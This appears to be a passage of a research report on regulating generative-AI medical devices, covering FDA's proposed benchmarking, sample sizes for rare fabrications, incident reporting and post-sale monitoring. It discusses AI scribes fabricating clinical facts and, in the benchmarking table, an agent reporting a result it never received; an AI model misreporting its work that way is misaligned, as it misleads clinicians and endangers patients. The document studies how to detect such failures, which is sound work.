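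According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper treats functions for patients as potentially riskier than those for professionals, because patients may not recognise a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to any such presumption. It contrasts a tool that collects points to discuss at the next appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine now. The distinction is reasonable if a clinician actually sees the output before the patient acts on it.

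Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Here, the device's independence stands in for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees the device. This substitution works only to the extent that oversight stops errors, and nobody has measured how many it stops for scribes. The grid also leaves out how often the device is wrong. A dosing tool that errs once in 50 answers gets the same place on the grid as one that errs once in 5,000, so the grid can help determine how much testing a product needs but not whether the product is good enough.

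As Covington points out, the paper also does not specify what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would let small differences in how makers describe their products cause large differences in their duties, and that makers would design around those boundaries. This fear is realistic, since under the MHRA's guidance on scribes, a marketing claim alone turns ordinary software into a medical device. The Chamber asks FDA for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine.

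### Ten elements of benchmarking

FDA loosely modeled its tests on how doctors are trained and evaluated. Medical schools don't examine students on every patient they might meet, and FDA thinks it may be unreasonable to test a generative device on every possible input, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The device would instead be given an exam, which FDA calls benchmarking, and then be tested in conditions closer to real practice.

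The maker would test the finished product, including its prompts, retrieval and safety filters, rather than the foundation model alone. In the Tortus study described earlier, changes to the prompt and workflow greatly altered how many fabrications the same model produced. The first two columns of the next table follow Innolitics' account of the ten elements. The third is this report's assessment of what testing each element would reveal about fabrication.

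| Element | What the test would examine | Would it expose fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates, and whether it does so too often or too rarely | Only if the invented content changes the urgency |
| Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, emotional manipulation, gradual drift off topic, needless refusals | Partly: a summariser that adds a diagnosis has left its scope |
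| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence, and whether the device defers to a clinician | Yes, if some questions have no answer in the record |
| Clinical knowledge and fidelity to the task | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions | Yes, if graders check each statement against its source |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, range of possible diagnoses, settling on one too soon | Rarely: it is better at finding omissions |
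| Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | Yes, for invented or altered figures |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, automation bias | No: a fluent fabrication may score well |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations | Yes, if the fabrication comes and goes |
| Performance across groups | Age and other demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Only as a difference between groups in a rate measured elsewhere |
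| Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, stopping for human approval | Yes, if the agent reports a result it never received |

FDA's paper lists fabrications that look authentic among the risks of generative devices. But none of the ten elements is named for them, even though the advisory committee had asked for hallucination rates. A maker could report a good average on every element without publishing a count of unsupported statements. Regulators could easily require that count for all outputs tested, whichever element the test was for.

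The element on uncertainty offers perhaps the most direct test. Suppose a tester deletes Mrs Ellis's weight from her record and asks again for her apixaban dose. At 82 she meets one of the labelling's three conditions, and her creatinine is below the limit, so the dose depends on whether she weighs more than 60 kg. The model should ask for her weight. If it instead assumes 70 kg, presents that as fact and recommends 5 mg, it has fabricated a measurement.

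The model may not invent a weight every time. If it does so on 5% of runs, a single run will probably miss the problem. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. Repetition is part of the robustness element, but checking only for consistent answers may mislead a tester, because a model at a low temperature setting can invent the same weight on all 59 runs.

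### Who sets the questions and who marks them

According to Innolitics, the paper acknowledges three weaknesses in public medical benchmarks: contamination, saturation and unrepresentative cases. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions and answers were in the model's training text, so the model may be recalling the answers. It is saturated when nearly every product gets almost full marks, so the scores no longer separate good products from bad ones. Its cases may also be tidier than real ones, with every relevant fact supplied and nothing else.

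If a model supplier won't disclose its training data, a device maker cannot rule out that the model was trained on the test questions, although the voluntary master files that FDA proposes for foundation models might help. The law firm WSGR reports that FDA also asks whether outside organisations could keep test sets secret. A test set is no longer secret once someone runs it through a supplier's servers, so the organisation holding it would have to replace questions regularly. Contamination matters less for a scribe, because the maker can test it on newly recorded consultations that no model has seen.

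FDA asks whether computer-generated data and virtual patients could speed up testing, and how to account for their differences from real data and patients. Virtual patients would make it easy to test hundreds of conversations about chest pain. But if another language model plays the patient, its answers will probably be more complete and orderly than those of someone who is frightened, deaf or repeatedly interrupted by a relative.

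The paper's principles for marking are stricter. Makers would fix the scoring rules and the pass mark in advance, and the adjudicators would be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. Fixing the rules first is essential for free text, because a company that chose its reviewing instruction after seeing the results could largely determine its reported error rate. In the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, changing the reviewing instruction more than tripled the share of notes with flagged errors.

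A language model acting as adjudicator would need the same independence, and Innolitics reads this as permission to use one. It suggests having people mark, for example, 1,000 reports and using those marked reports to prepare an automated grader for the other 9,000. In 2024 it proposed to FDA that engineers and radiologists audit such a grader against acceptance rates above 95%.

A grader can agree with human experts on almost every output and still miss serious fabrications. If 3,000 outputs contain three serious fabrications, a grader that approves everything will agree with the experts on 2,997 outputs, or 99.9%, and miss all three fabrications. The useful figure is the share of fabrications that the grader catches, which a maker can measure by planting some. If the grader finds all of 59 planted fabrications, the maker can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of fabrications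 like those. However, the planted fabrications have to resemble the model's own, and people would still have to check for omissions.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarking takes place away from patients, and a device that does well there may fail in a busy clinic. FDA therefore considers a second stage, clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

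1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on data from past patients, with synthetic data where real data are scarce.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic, but its output is recorded and kept out of patients' care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play the patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, either blinded or unblinded.
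5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, the maker follows new patients.

FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. For testing fabrication, a more rigorous method is not reliably more informative. Using actors as patients may be the best choice, because the researchers know everything the patient said and can leave deliberate gaps in the script. Biro and colleagues tested two AI scribes in a similar way. Each case is expensive, however, which keeps samples small.

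Retrospective evaluation suits a scribe if the hospital has kept its recordings, but it works less well for a chatbot, which will ask its own questions that past patients can't answer. A shadow deployment provides many real cases at no risk to patients, though someone still has to compare the outputs with what happened. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants FDA to give examples of when shadow testing would be reliable enough to support a review.

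Clinician adjudication finds only the errors that clinicians notice. A prospective trial can have the same limitation. The UCLA trial of scribes, for example, relied on physicians' own reports of inaccuracies. A prospective study is still the best way to find out whether errors get past the user and affect treatment. But researchers could measure how often users catch errors without putting patients at risk, by running the planted-error experiment described earlier using actors in place of patients.

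The MHRA works on such questions in the AI Airlock, a regulatory "sandbox" it opened in 2024 so that makers could try out ways of producing evidence with the regulator. Two products in its pilot used language models to write text. Philips's product drafted the "impression", the closing summary of a radiology report, and Automedica's SmartGuideline answered clinicians' questions from the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatment. The two need different tests for fabrication. A tester can compare SmartGuideline's answer with the guideline, sentence by sentence. A radiology impression can faithfully summarise the report's findings and still be wrong about the patient, if the radiologist overlooked something in the image. It can also go beyond the written findings and happen to be right. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether to check the impression against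 the report or the image.

### As good as which clinician?

Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so a test needs some other standard. FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is the one who ranks in the middle of a group by performance on the same cases.

The majority answer of a panel of doctors is usually a harder standard to meet than the median doctor's performance. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Real doctors share training and often make the same mistakes, so the gap is smaller in practice, but a device could still match the median doctor and fall short of the panel. FDA also asks whether to compare the device with generalists or specialists.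 A skin tool that matches the median family doctor may perform well below the median dermatologist.

According to WSGR, FDA raises two further possibilities. The maker could test the clinician and the device together, which makes sense for products whose safety depends on a clinician reviewing the output. It could also compare the device with what patients would get without it, such as a long wait for a specialist or no treatment at all. That comparison is realistic for someone with depression who cannot find a therapist, but it sets a low standard that drops further as services get worse.

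All these comparisons have a weakness in measuring fabrication. Suppose a doctor and a scribe each make ten mistakes in 1,000 notes. The doctor's are mostly omissions, while the scribe's include two allergies that nobody mentioned. Doctors are much more used to gaps in each other's notes than to invented facts. A fair comparison would therefore report each kind of error separately and allow for what doctors record from observation.

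### How many cases are enough

Lenz considers FDA's methods reasonable and expects the difficulty to lie in sample sizes and statistics. FDA concedes that these studies might not follow the usual calculations and asks for suggestions. The problem is easy to state for a rare, serious error. If each output has a probability p of containing a serious fabrication, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is

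P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a maker that finds no serious fabrication in 300 cases can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases with none. None of the scribe studies described earlier had close to that many graded notes. Fox and colleagues collected 565 notes, but even if the notes were independent and none contained a serious fabrication, they could have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 190.

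A requirement of no errors in 3,000 cases is also hard on good products. A device with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, five times better than required, has only a 55% chance of passing. The maker can improve its chances by planning a larger test that allows for an error or two:

| Serious fabrications allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 |
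|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

The maker has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans for 3,000 cases, finds an error and continues to 4,750, it has given itself two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Someone also has to compare each note with its transcript, which takes about ten minutes at the reading speeds assumed earlier. For 3,000 notes that is 500 hours, or 1,000 if two clinicians read each one. This makes automated graders appealing, but an imperfect grader increases the number of cases needed. If it catches 80% of serious fabrications, finding none in 3,000 cases shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 800, and the maker needs 3,750 cases to show that it is below about 1 in 1,000.

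The assumption most likely to fail is that the outputs are independent. A company might write 300 patient scripts and run each ten times, producing 3,000 outputs. If a script that causes a fabrication tends to cause it on every run, those outputs amount to little more than 300 independent cases, and the upper limit on the fabrication rate is close to 1 in 100. Repeated runs are still useful because they find fabrications that appear only on some runs, but the company cannot count them as new patients.

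The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. If patients with a particular accent make up 5% of the sample, they contribute 150 cases, and finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for this group is below 2%. A company that wants to make the same claim for these patients as for everyone else needs 3,000 cases from this group.

Comparing a device with clinicians requires even larger samples. Suppose doctors and a device both make serious errors in 2 of every 1,000 notes, and the maker wants to show that the device's error rate is higher by no more than 1 in 1,000. With the usual 5% risk of passing a device that is worse by that much, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equal to the doctors, the maker needs roughly 25,000 notes from each. Few companies could pay for a study that large before they have sold anything. This is one reason makers are drawn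 to an idea FDA has asked about, which is whether closer monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty before it.

### Where the pass mark comes from

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and FDA's paper does not propose one of its own. In ordinary device development, a company first writes design inputs, which are specific product requirements, and derives its pass marks from them. Lenz's main criticism is that the paper discusses how to measure performance without explaining how a company should write design inputs for a product whose output varies. Lenz argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing.

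Some functions have requirements that are easy to test. A tester can check "The dose shall match the current labelling", but not "The summary shall be accurate", because two competent graders may disagree about what "accurate" means. The maker of an AI scribe could instead require that no drug, dose, allergy, diagnosis or examination finding appear in a note without support in the recording, and that fewer than 1 note in 1,000 break this rule. Whether that rate is acceptable is a judgement about patients rather than statistics. Applied to all the notes that UW Health's scribe had drafted by January 2026, the limit would allow about 200 notes with such an unsupported entry. For an AI therapist that works by telephone, even writing the requirement would be difficult, since much of what a good therapist tells a patient has no source to check it against.

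Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation. In device law, verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. The new terms may cause problems, because talk of competence invites comparison with a medical licence. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The paper leaves open whether FDA has the legal powers for what it describes. Lenz thinks the ideas about design and testing before sale fit within existing processes, while those about control after sale may need new powers. This seems right for the tests, because FDA ordinarily asks companies to prove that their products do what they are sold to do.

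Another reason the Chamber dislikes the word "competency" is that, in its view, a general claim of competence would imply abilities that nobody has tested. It wants tests of defined tasks, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, with a statement of where the device is unreliable. FDA's proposal already ties the tests to the device's intended use, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

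FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, health-care providers and device companies. Commenters disagreed over who should do the evaluating. Vaidya reports that provider groups told FDA developers are best equipped for it, while the Chamber wants FDA to develop the standards with industry and standards bodies rather than alone. Both proposals would give companies a large part in evaluating their own products, which makes independent adjudicators and secret test sets more important.

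Companies differ over how much they need guidance specific to generative AI. Elad Walach, chief executive of Aidoc, which is developing a tool to draft X-ray reports, told MedTech Dive that it would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and warned that without leadership from FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules. For now, a company can ask FDA to comment on its test plan before applying. Innolitics published one such request from October 2024, but most companies keep theirs confidential, so a competitor with the same problem has to submit its own.

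## What incident reporting catches and misses

A company that tests 3,000 notes before sale has a better-than-even chance of missing a type of fabrication that occurs once in 5,000 notes. After doctors have used the product for a million notes, that type of fabrication will have appeared about 200 times. Device law then depends on someone noticing the error, connecting it with the product, and telling the maker or the regulator.

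### What the law requires after sale

All three systems require manufacturers to report serious harm, but they differ in their deadlines, who else must report, and how they treat less serious errors.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a maker must report | A death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed, or a malfunction likely to contribute to one if it recurred | An incident that led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in health | As in the EU |
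| Normal deadline | 30 calendar days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 5 working days if the maker must act to prevent substantial harm to the public | 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, 2 days for a serious public health threat | As in the EU |
| Less serious errors | Makers keep complaint files | Makers report significant increases | As in the EU |
| Hospitals | 10 working days for deaths and serious injuries | Depends on national law | Voluntary, through the Yellow Card scheme |
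| Family doctors | No duty | Depends on national law | Voluntary, through the Yellow Card scheme |

Articles 87 and 88 of the EU MDR set out the EU's reporting duties, and regulations in force since 16 June 2025 set out Britain's. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* exempts physicians' offices altogether, and hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a serious injury narrowly, as one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. The EU also counts serious temporary harm and near misses. A false aspirin allergy in the notes of a patient with chest pain could therefore be reportable in the EU even if a nurse spotted it in time.

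Article 88 comes closest to covering ordinary text errors. A maker has to state in its technical file how often it expects non-serious incidents, and report a statistically significant increase if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. Say a scribe's maker expects 20 complaints a month about wrong drug names and receives 35 after a model update. Chance alone would produce 35 or more in fewer than one month in 500, so the maker should investigate and may have to report. This comparison works even if doctors complain about only one error in a hundred, as long as that share stays the same. But if errors double while doctors, growing used to the product, notice half the share they did before, complaints stay level and the maker sees no trend.

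EU makers also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for Class IIa devices and every year for Classes IIb and III. These include sales figures and, where practicable, how often people use the device. Makers of generative devices in Class IIa or IIb send the report to the notified body, and regulators can see it on request. Makers of Class I devices write a simpler report with no fixed interval. Great Britain has similar requirements.

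### One sentence about Prozac

One of the scribes in Stanciuc's account wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant they had not discussed. Stanciuc describes no harm from it, so the rest of this example is invented. The doctor misses the sentence and signs the note. Five months later a colleague reads it, finds no current prescription, assumes it has lapsed and issues a new one. The patient also takes apixaban, a blood thinner. Combining it with an antidepressant like Prozac raises the risk of bleeding, and she is hospitalised with a bleeding stomach.

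A scribe that only documents consultations is not a device in Great Britain, so its maker has no duty to report this. The same is probably true in the United States. In Sweden, where the regulator put a similar product in Class IIa, the maker would have to report it. Even when the scribe is a device, a report is unlikely.

The best result for the patient is that the doctor spots a fabricated sentence in the note and deletes it, but the maker may then learn nothing from the error. US law requires makers to evaluate every complaint, which FDA defines as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a device. A doctor who only deletes the sentence has not made a complaint, even if the company's servers hold both versions of the note.

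If the doctor misses a false sentence in the notes, the patient may be the only other person who could object to it. Many patients do not know that an AI scribe wrote their notes. In a YouGov poll for Healthwatch in April 2026, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of any AI scribing, though Healthwatch points out that many of those appointments may not have involved any. Still, a patient who finds a false sentence will naturally blame the doctor.

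The doctor's signature encourages this. One patient, a health professional, told Healthwatch that a summary had given her a wrong diagnosis and that staff explained it as a typo. An incident recorded as a typing error will never reach the scribe's maker. Under US law, the signature should make no difference, because the Code of Federal Regulations lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury. A maker can more plausibly argue that the device did not malfunction. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended, so if the specification allows one unsupported drug per 1,000 notes, the maker may regard the Prozac entry as within it.

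The delay makes the cause even harder to find. The hospital that treats the bleeding may never have used the scribe. Its staff see a well-known interaction between two drugs, and if they report anything, they will probably report a drug reaction. To find the real cause, someone would have to ask why the colleague prescribed Prozac, trace the instruction to a five-month-old note, and doubt a sentence a doctor had signed.

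Even if someone reports a fabrication to the maker, the maker may not be able to reproduce it. The recording may be gone, as it may have been for Rebecca Green, whose urologist could not establish how a mention of psychedelic mushrooms got into her letter. If the recording survives, the maker can run it through the model again, but the model may write a correct note this time. A fabrication that appears in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the original note was written.

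Reporting should work better for a device like UpDoc's insulin app, because the reporting rules work best for sudden harm with a measurable cause. If the agent records a glucose reading of 62 as 162 and raises the dose, the patient may collapse within hours, and a doctor will ask about insulin straight away. The patient's meter may still show 62 while the app shows 162.

### What the American database contains

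FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Besides the mandatory reports, it holds voluntary ones from health professionals, patients and consumers, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. By contrast, the EU's equivalent restricts access to manufacturers' incident reports, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Adverse-Event Reporting Compared*.

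*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on AI devices. It covers 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to 823 devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Of the reports, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. According to both death reports, the device was not to blame.

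A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 reports and a glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The researchers write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but this can't be right, because the four largest product categories in their own breakdown add up to only 82%. They suggest that the makers of the top two products may simply be more diligent about reporting, so the high counts don't mean that these products are the most dangerous.

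None of the reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. In several cases, the glucose monitor's maker had asked the user for more information and received no reply.

The categories also fit AI badly. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from that one patient whether the software malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly wrong, but no report about a single patient would reveal that. Fabricated text is easier to report in this respect, since the sentence about Prozac is false whatever happens to other patients. But a rise in fabrications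 shows up only across many notes.

In one case, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis product and later needed urgent treatment. The maker traced the error to a human analyst, not the software, but still filed an injury report. Babic and colleagues treat this as a misclassification. Excluding human error from incident reports on AI scribes would be a mistake, because a clinician's failure to catch a fluent but false statement is one of the main ways a scribe can hurt someone.

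The study's data end two years before UpDoc's clearance, so they cannot show how MAUDE handles generative devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a later study, used reports published up to August 2024. It sorted device problems into the 27 top-level categories of an international coding system, one of which covers both conventional software and AI. Finding fabrications in that category would require reading the report narratives, which Babic and colleagues consider impractical on a large scale.

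### Why a count of reports gives no rate

The number of reports about a product depends on four things:

reports = uses × errors per use × share noticed × share of those reported.

A regulator usually knows only the number of reports, not how often a product is used or what share of its errors are reported. If scribe A has 40 reports from two million notes and scribe B has four from 20,000, A has one report per 50,000 notes and B has one per 5,000, a rate ten times higher. But both products could still have the same error rate. If one in 50 of A's errors leads to a report and one in five of B's does, A has made 2,000 errors and B has made 20, which is one error per 1,000 notes for each.

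FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that nobody can determine the incidence, prevalence or cause of an event from these reports alone. It cites under-reporting, inaccurate and unverified reports, and missing information about how often people use each device. The EU's periodic reports can supply the number of uses, at least to the notified body, but the share of errors that users notice remains unknown.

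Reports can still reveal that a problem exists. MAUDE has only two reports about a remote patient monitoring platform, and both describe emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people. Neither patient suffered serious harm, but two reports are enough to justify an investigation, however often such failures occur.

### Five Yellow Cards

The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme lets clinicians and patients report problems with medicines and devices. In the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026, it received five reports about AI scribes, according to HSJ (2026), a trade publication for NHS managers. The reports concerned incorrect information, patients' consent, and errors in saving files.

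Far more errors had evidently occurred than the five reported. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025, found 141 who used a scribe. Of these, 45 (32%) saw errors often or always, and 20 described errors with significant to critical implications. If each of those 20 had filed one report, the national total would have risen from five to 25. The doctors volunteered for an online survey, and 86% of the users had the same product, so the percentages may not hold for scribes generally, but the contrast with five reports hardly depends on them.

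Reporting was also harder than it needed to be. When HSJ searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 suppliers on NHS England's registry, the site recognised only three. The MHRA said people could have used a separate form, and it added the other 20 suppliers after HSJ asked. Hugh Harvey, founder of the consultancy Hardian Health, blamed a lack of awareness and the effort involved.

MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses. Health professionals cited workload as a reason for under-reporting, and some did not know that the reporting scheme covered AI devices. Respondents asked for guidance on what to report and for a national system for AI incidents; one health professional wanted it to list hallucinations specifically. In each main group, including industry, between 61% and 68% of respondents thought the rules on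 surveillance after sale were insufficient.

The commission's final report followed in September 2026. It recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme and fining manufacturers that break the law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Neither change would create a duty to report errors by scribes that are not classed as medical devices. The commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, which could matter more for scribes. The government has yet to respond in full.

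### The safety investigator's inquiry

Hospitals have their own incident systems, and NHS staff can also record an event in a national system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, whether or not it involved a device. American clinicians can report voluntarily to the FDA. These routes avoid the legal question of what counts as a device, but someone still has to recognise that the AI scribe caused the problem.

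The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English health care without assigning blame, can investigate without waiting for an incident report. It opened an investigation of AI scribes in August 2026, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that stakeholders, including national bodies, had raised possible safety problems. HSSIB found that earlier work had focused on efficiency, and that routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone was identifying new risks.

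The investigators will ask how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm, what the risks are, and who believes they are accountable, locally and nationally. They have invited patients, families and staff to come forward. The law generally requires HSSIB to keep what witnesses tell it confidential, so a doctor can admit to signing a false sentence with less fear of the consequences. Investigators can also trace a case like the Prozac one back from the patient's hospital stay, which no reporting form does.

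The inquiry covers only acute hospital care for adults, so it excludes family practices, where HSJ found scribes already in wide use. It will study a handful of cases in depth, which will not yield an error rate. HSSIB expects to publish in summer 2027, but its own future is uncertain because the government plans to transfer its functions to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and rates health services. The government argues that the move will connect learning with action more closely. Titcombe, chief executive of Patient Safety Watch, objects that regulation and investigation serve different purposes. A doctor may well be less candid with an organisation that also inspects the hospital.

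*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, wants patients and professionals to have easy ways to raise concerns. Healthwatch asks more specifically that providers tell patients whom to contact when they find an error in their records, and that regulators agree on which body takes complaints about scribes.

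### Why regulators ask only about serious harm

Regulators have good reasons for not collecting every error. Lawmakers designed these systems around physical products such as stents and hip implants, whose failures are fairly rare and often grave, whereas text errors are common and mostly harmless. At the Californian pilot's rate, UW Health's scribe would have produced about 11,000 drafts with a potentially serious error. A hundred health systems of that size would produce 1.1 million reports if clinicians filed one for each. MAUDE received 14.4 million device records from 2020 to 2025, by MedDeviceGuide's count, or about 2.4 million a year. The scribe reports would increase that volume by almost half and make the two reports about failed emergency alerts even harder to find.

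Clinicians would also have to write the reports. At five minutes each, 1.1 million reports would take about 92,000 hours, and a doctor who had to report every wrong dose might stop looking for them.

FDA has dealt with large volumes of reports before, including those from glucose meters, which people with diabetes use several times a day. The agency let some makers send summaries of these reports to a separate database that the public could not search (Medical Xpress, 2019). FDA closed the programme in 2019 after journalists drew attention to it. A newer scheme, open since August 2018, lets eligible makers summarise malfunctions every quarter.

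The defence assumes that serious cases are reported and trivial ones are not. For fabricated text, whether a case is reported depends at least as much on how visible the error is. MAUDE contains a report from a man who used an expired test strip in his glucose monitor, but the bleeding caused by the Prozac entry would probably never be reported there. Asking doctors for more reports would not solve this, because the doctor who signed the note did not know anything was wrong. A quarterly summary would be less work than individual reports, and a scribe's maker could include the number of notes its product had drafted. But if the maker counted only complaints, the summary would still omit fabrications nobody noticed.

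## Monitoring open-ended output after a device is sold

Nobody will report an error like the sentence about Prozac until somebody notices it. To find such errors sooner, a maker or regulator has to compare what a product wrote with its source. According to Innolitics, FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raised three ways to monitor generative devices: repeating the premarket benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift, a change in performance over time. The EU MDR already requires makers to actively gather data on their devices' performance, but it does not require them to read samples of generated text.

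### Benchmarks, samples and drift

To repeat a benchmark, a maker gives the device the same questions as before sale and applies the same pass mark. This takes little work because the maker already has the questions and answers. It can show that the product has changed, for example because a new prompt has made the apixaban dosing tool more likely to overlook a patient's weight.

Rerunning the benchmark cannot show that conditions around the product have changed. Suppose a hospital laboratory switches from reporting creatinine in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre. An 82-year-old man who weighs 75 kg has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL, which the laboratory now reports as 97. A tool that did not account for the new unit would compare 97 with the labelling's limit of 1.5 mg/dL. It would then count two of the three conditions for a lower dose instead of one and halve his anticoagulant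 dose, leaving him less protected against a stroke. The tool would still pass the benchmark, because the benchmark patients' results would still be in the old unit.

An exam also becomes less useful when its questions are reused. The maker sees which questions the device fails and will probably fix those first, so the score can rise without any benefit to patients. New questions avoid this problem, but a lower score may only mean that they are harder.

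Clinicians who read a sample of real outputs can catch errors caused by the laboratory's change of unit as well as those caused by a bad prompt. They need the source to check against, which for a scribe means keeping recordings. For a chatbot, the reviewers can read everything the patient typed but cannot check whether it was true. According to RAPS, FDA's outside advisers suggested similar measures in November 2024, including periodic internal review of chat transcripts, reporting of errors to the manufacturer, and a central database of errors. In the 2026 version, the reviewers are independent clinicians, which seems wiser because a company's own staff have a reason to judge a doubtful sentence leniently.

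A maker watches for drift by tracking figures that the product already generates. For a scribe, these might be the length of the notes, the share of words that doctors change, and the share of drug names in the notes that do not appear in the transcript. These figures cover every note and can reveal a sudden change within days, but they measure quality only indirectly. If doctors start changing fewer words, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them.

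At the 2024 meeting, committee member Chevon Rariy said that comparing drafts of generated reports with the final versions might miss changes in a model that keeps learning. According to FDA's summary, Dr Dreyer, a speaker, replied that each output still needs monitoring and proposed validating any change in the underlying foundation model separately. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) includes the same idea among the considerations for monitoring, so a maker might have to monitor a model it does not own for drift, hallucinations and unexpected outputs.

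### How many notes someone has to read

Suppose clinicians review 200 of a scribe's notes each month and normally find a serious error in 1% of them, or two notes. An update then doubles the rate to 2%, or four notes. The count will vary by chance, and if errors occur independently, the probability of finding exactly k when the expected number is λ is close to

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The maker might decide to investigate whenever the count reaches five. With an expected count of two, the probabilities of finding zero to four errors add up to 0.947, so a false alarm occurs in about 5% of months. With an expected count of four, they add up to 0.629, so the alarm catches the doubled rate in only 37% of months. Reviewing ten times as many notes makes a large difference:

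| | 200 notes a month | 2,000 notes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors expected at the old rate of 1% | 2 | 20 |
| Serious errors expected at the new rate of 2% | 4 | 40 |
| Count that triggers an investigation | 5 or more | 28 or more |
| Months with a false alarm, if the rate stays at 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of catching the rise in the first month | 37% | 98% |
| Reading time at ten minutes a note | 33 hours | 333 hours |

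The larger review would take 333 hours a month, which is full-time work for about two clinicians. The smaller one is feasible but slow. It takes 2.7 months on average to raise the alarm, and a quarter of the time it takes more than three. If the hospitals using the scribe produce 20,000 notes a month, the doubled error rate adds 200 notes with serious errors each month, or about 540 over 2.7 months. Setting the alarm at four errors would catch the rise in 57% of months, but it would also increase false alarms to 14% of months.

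These figures depend on the number of notes reviewed and hardly at all on how many notes the scribe produces. That favours the maker over a single hospital, because the maker can combine samples from all its customers. But combining them can hide a local problem. If ten hospitals each contribute 200 notes and the error rate doubles at only one of them, the expected total rises from 20 to 22, and the alarm, set at 28, sounds in about 12% of months. That hospital would be more likely to detect the increase by monitoring its own 200 notes separately.

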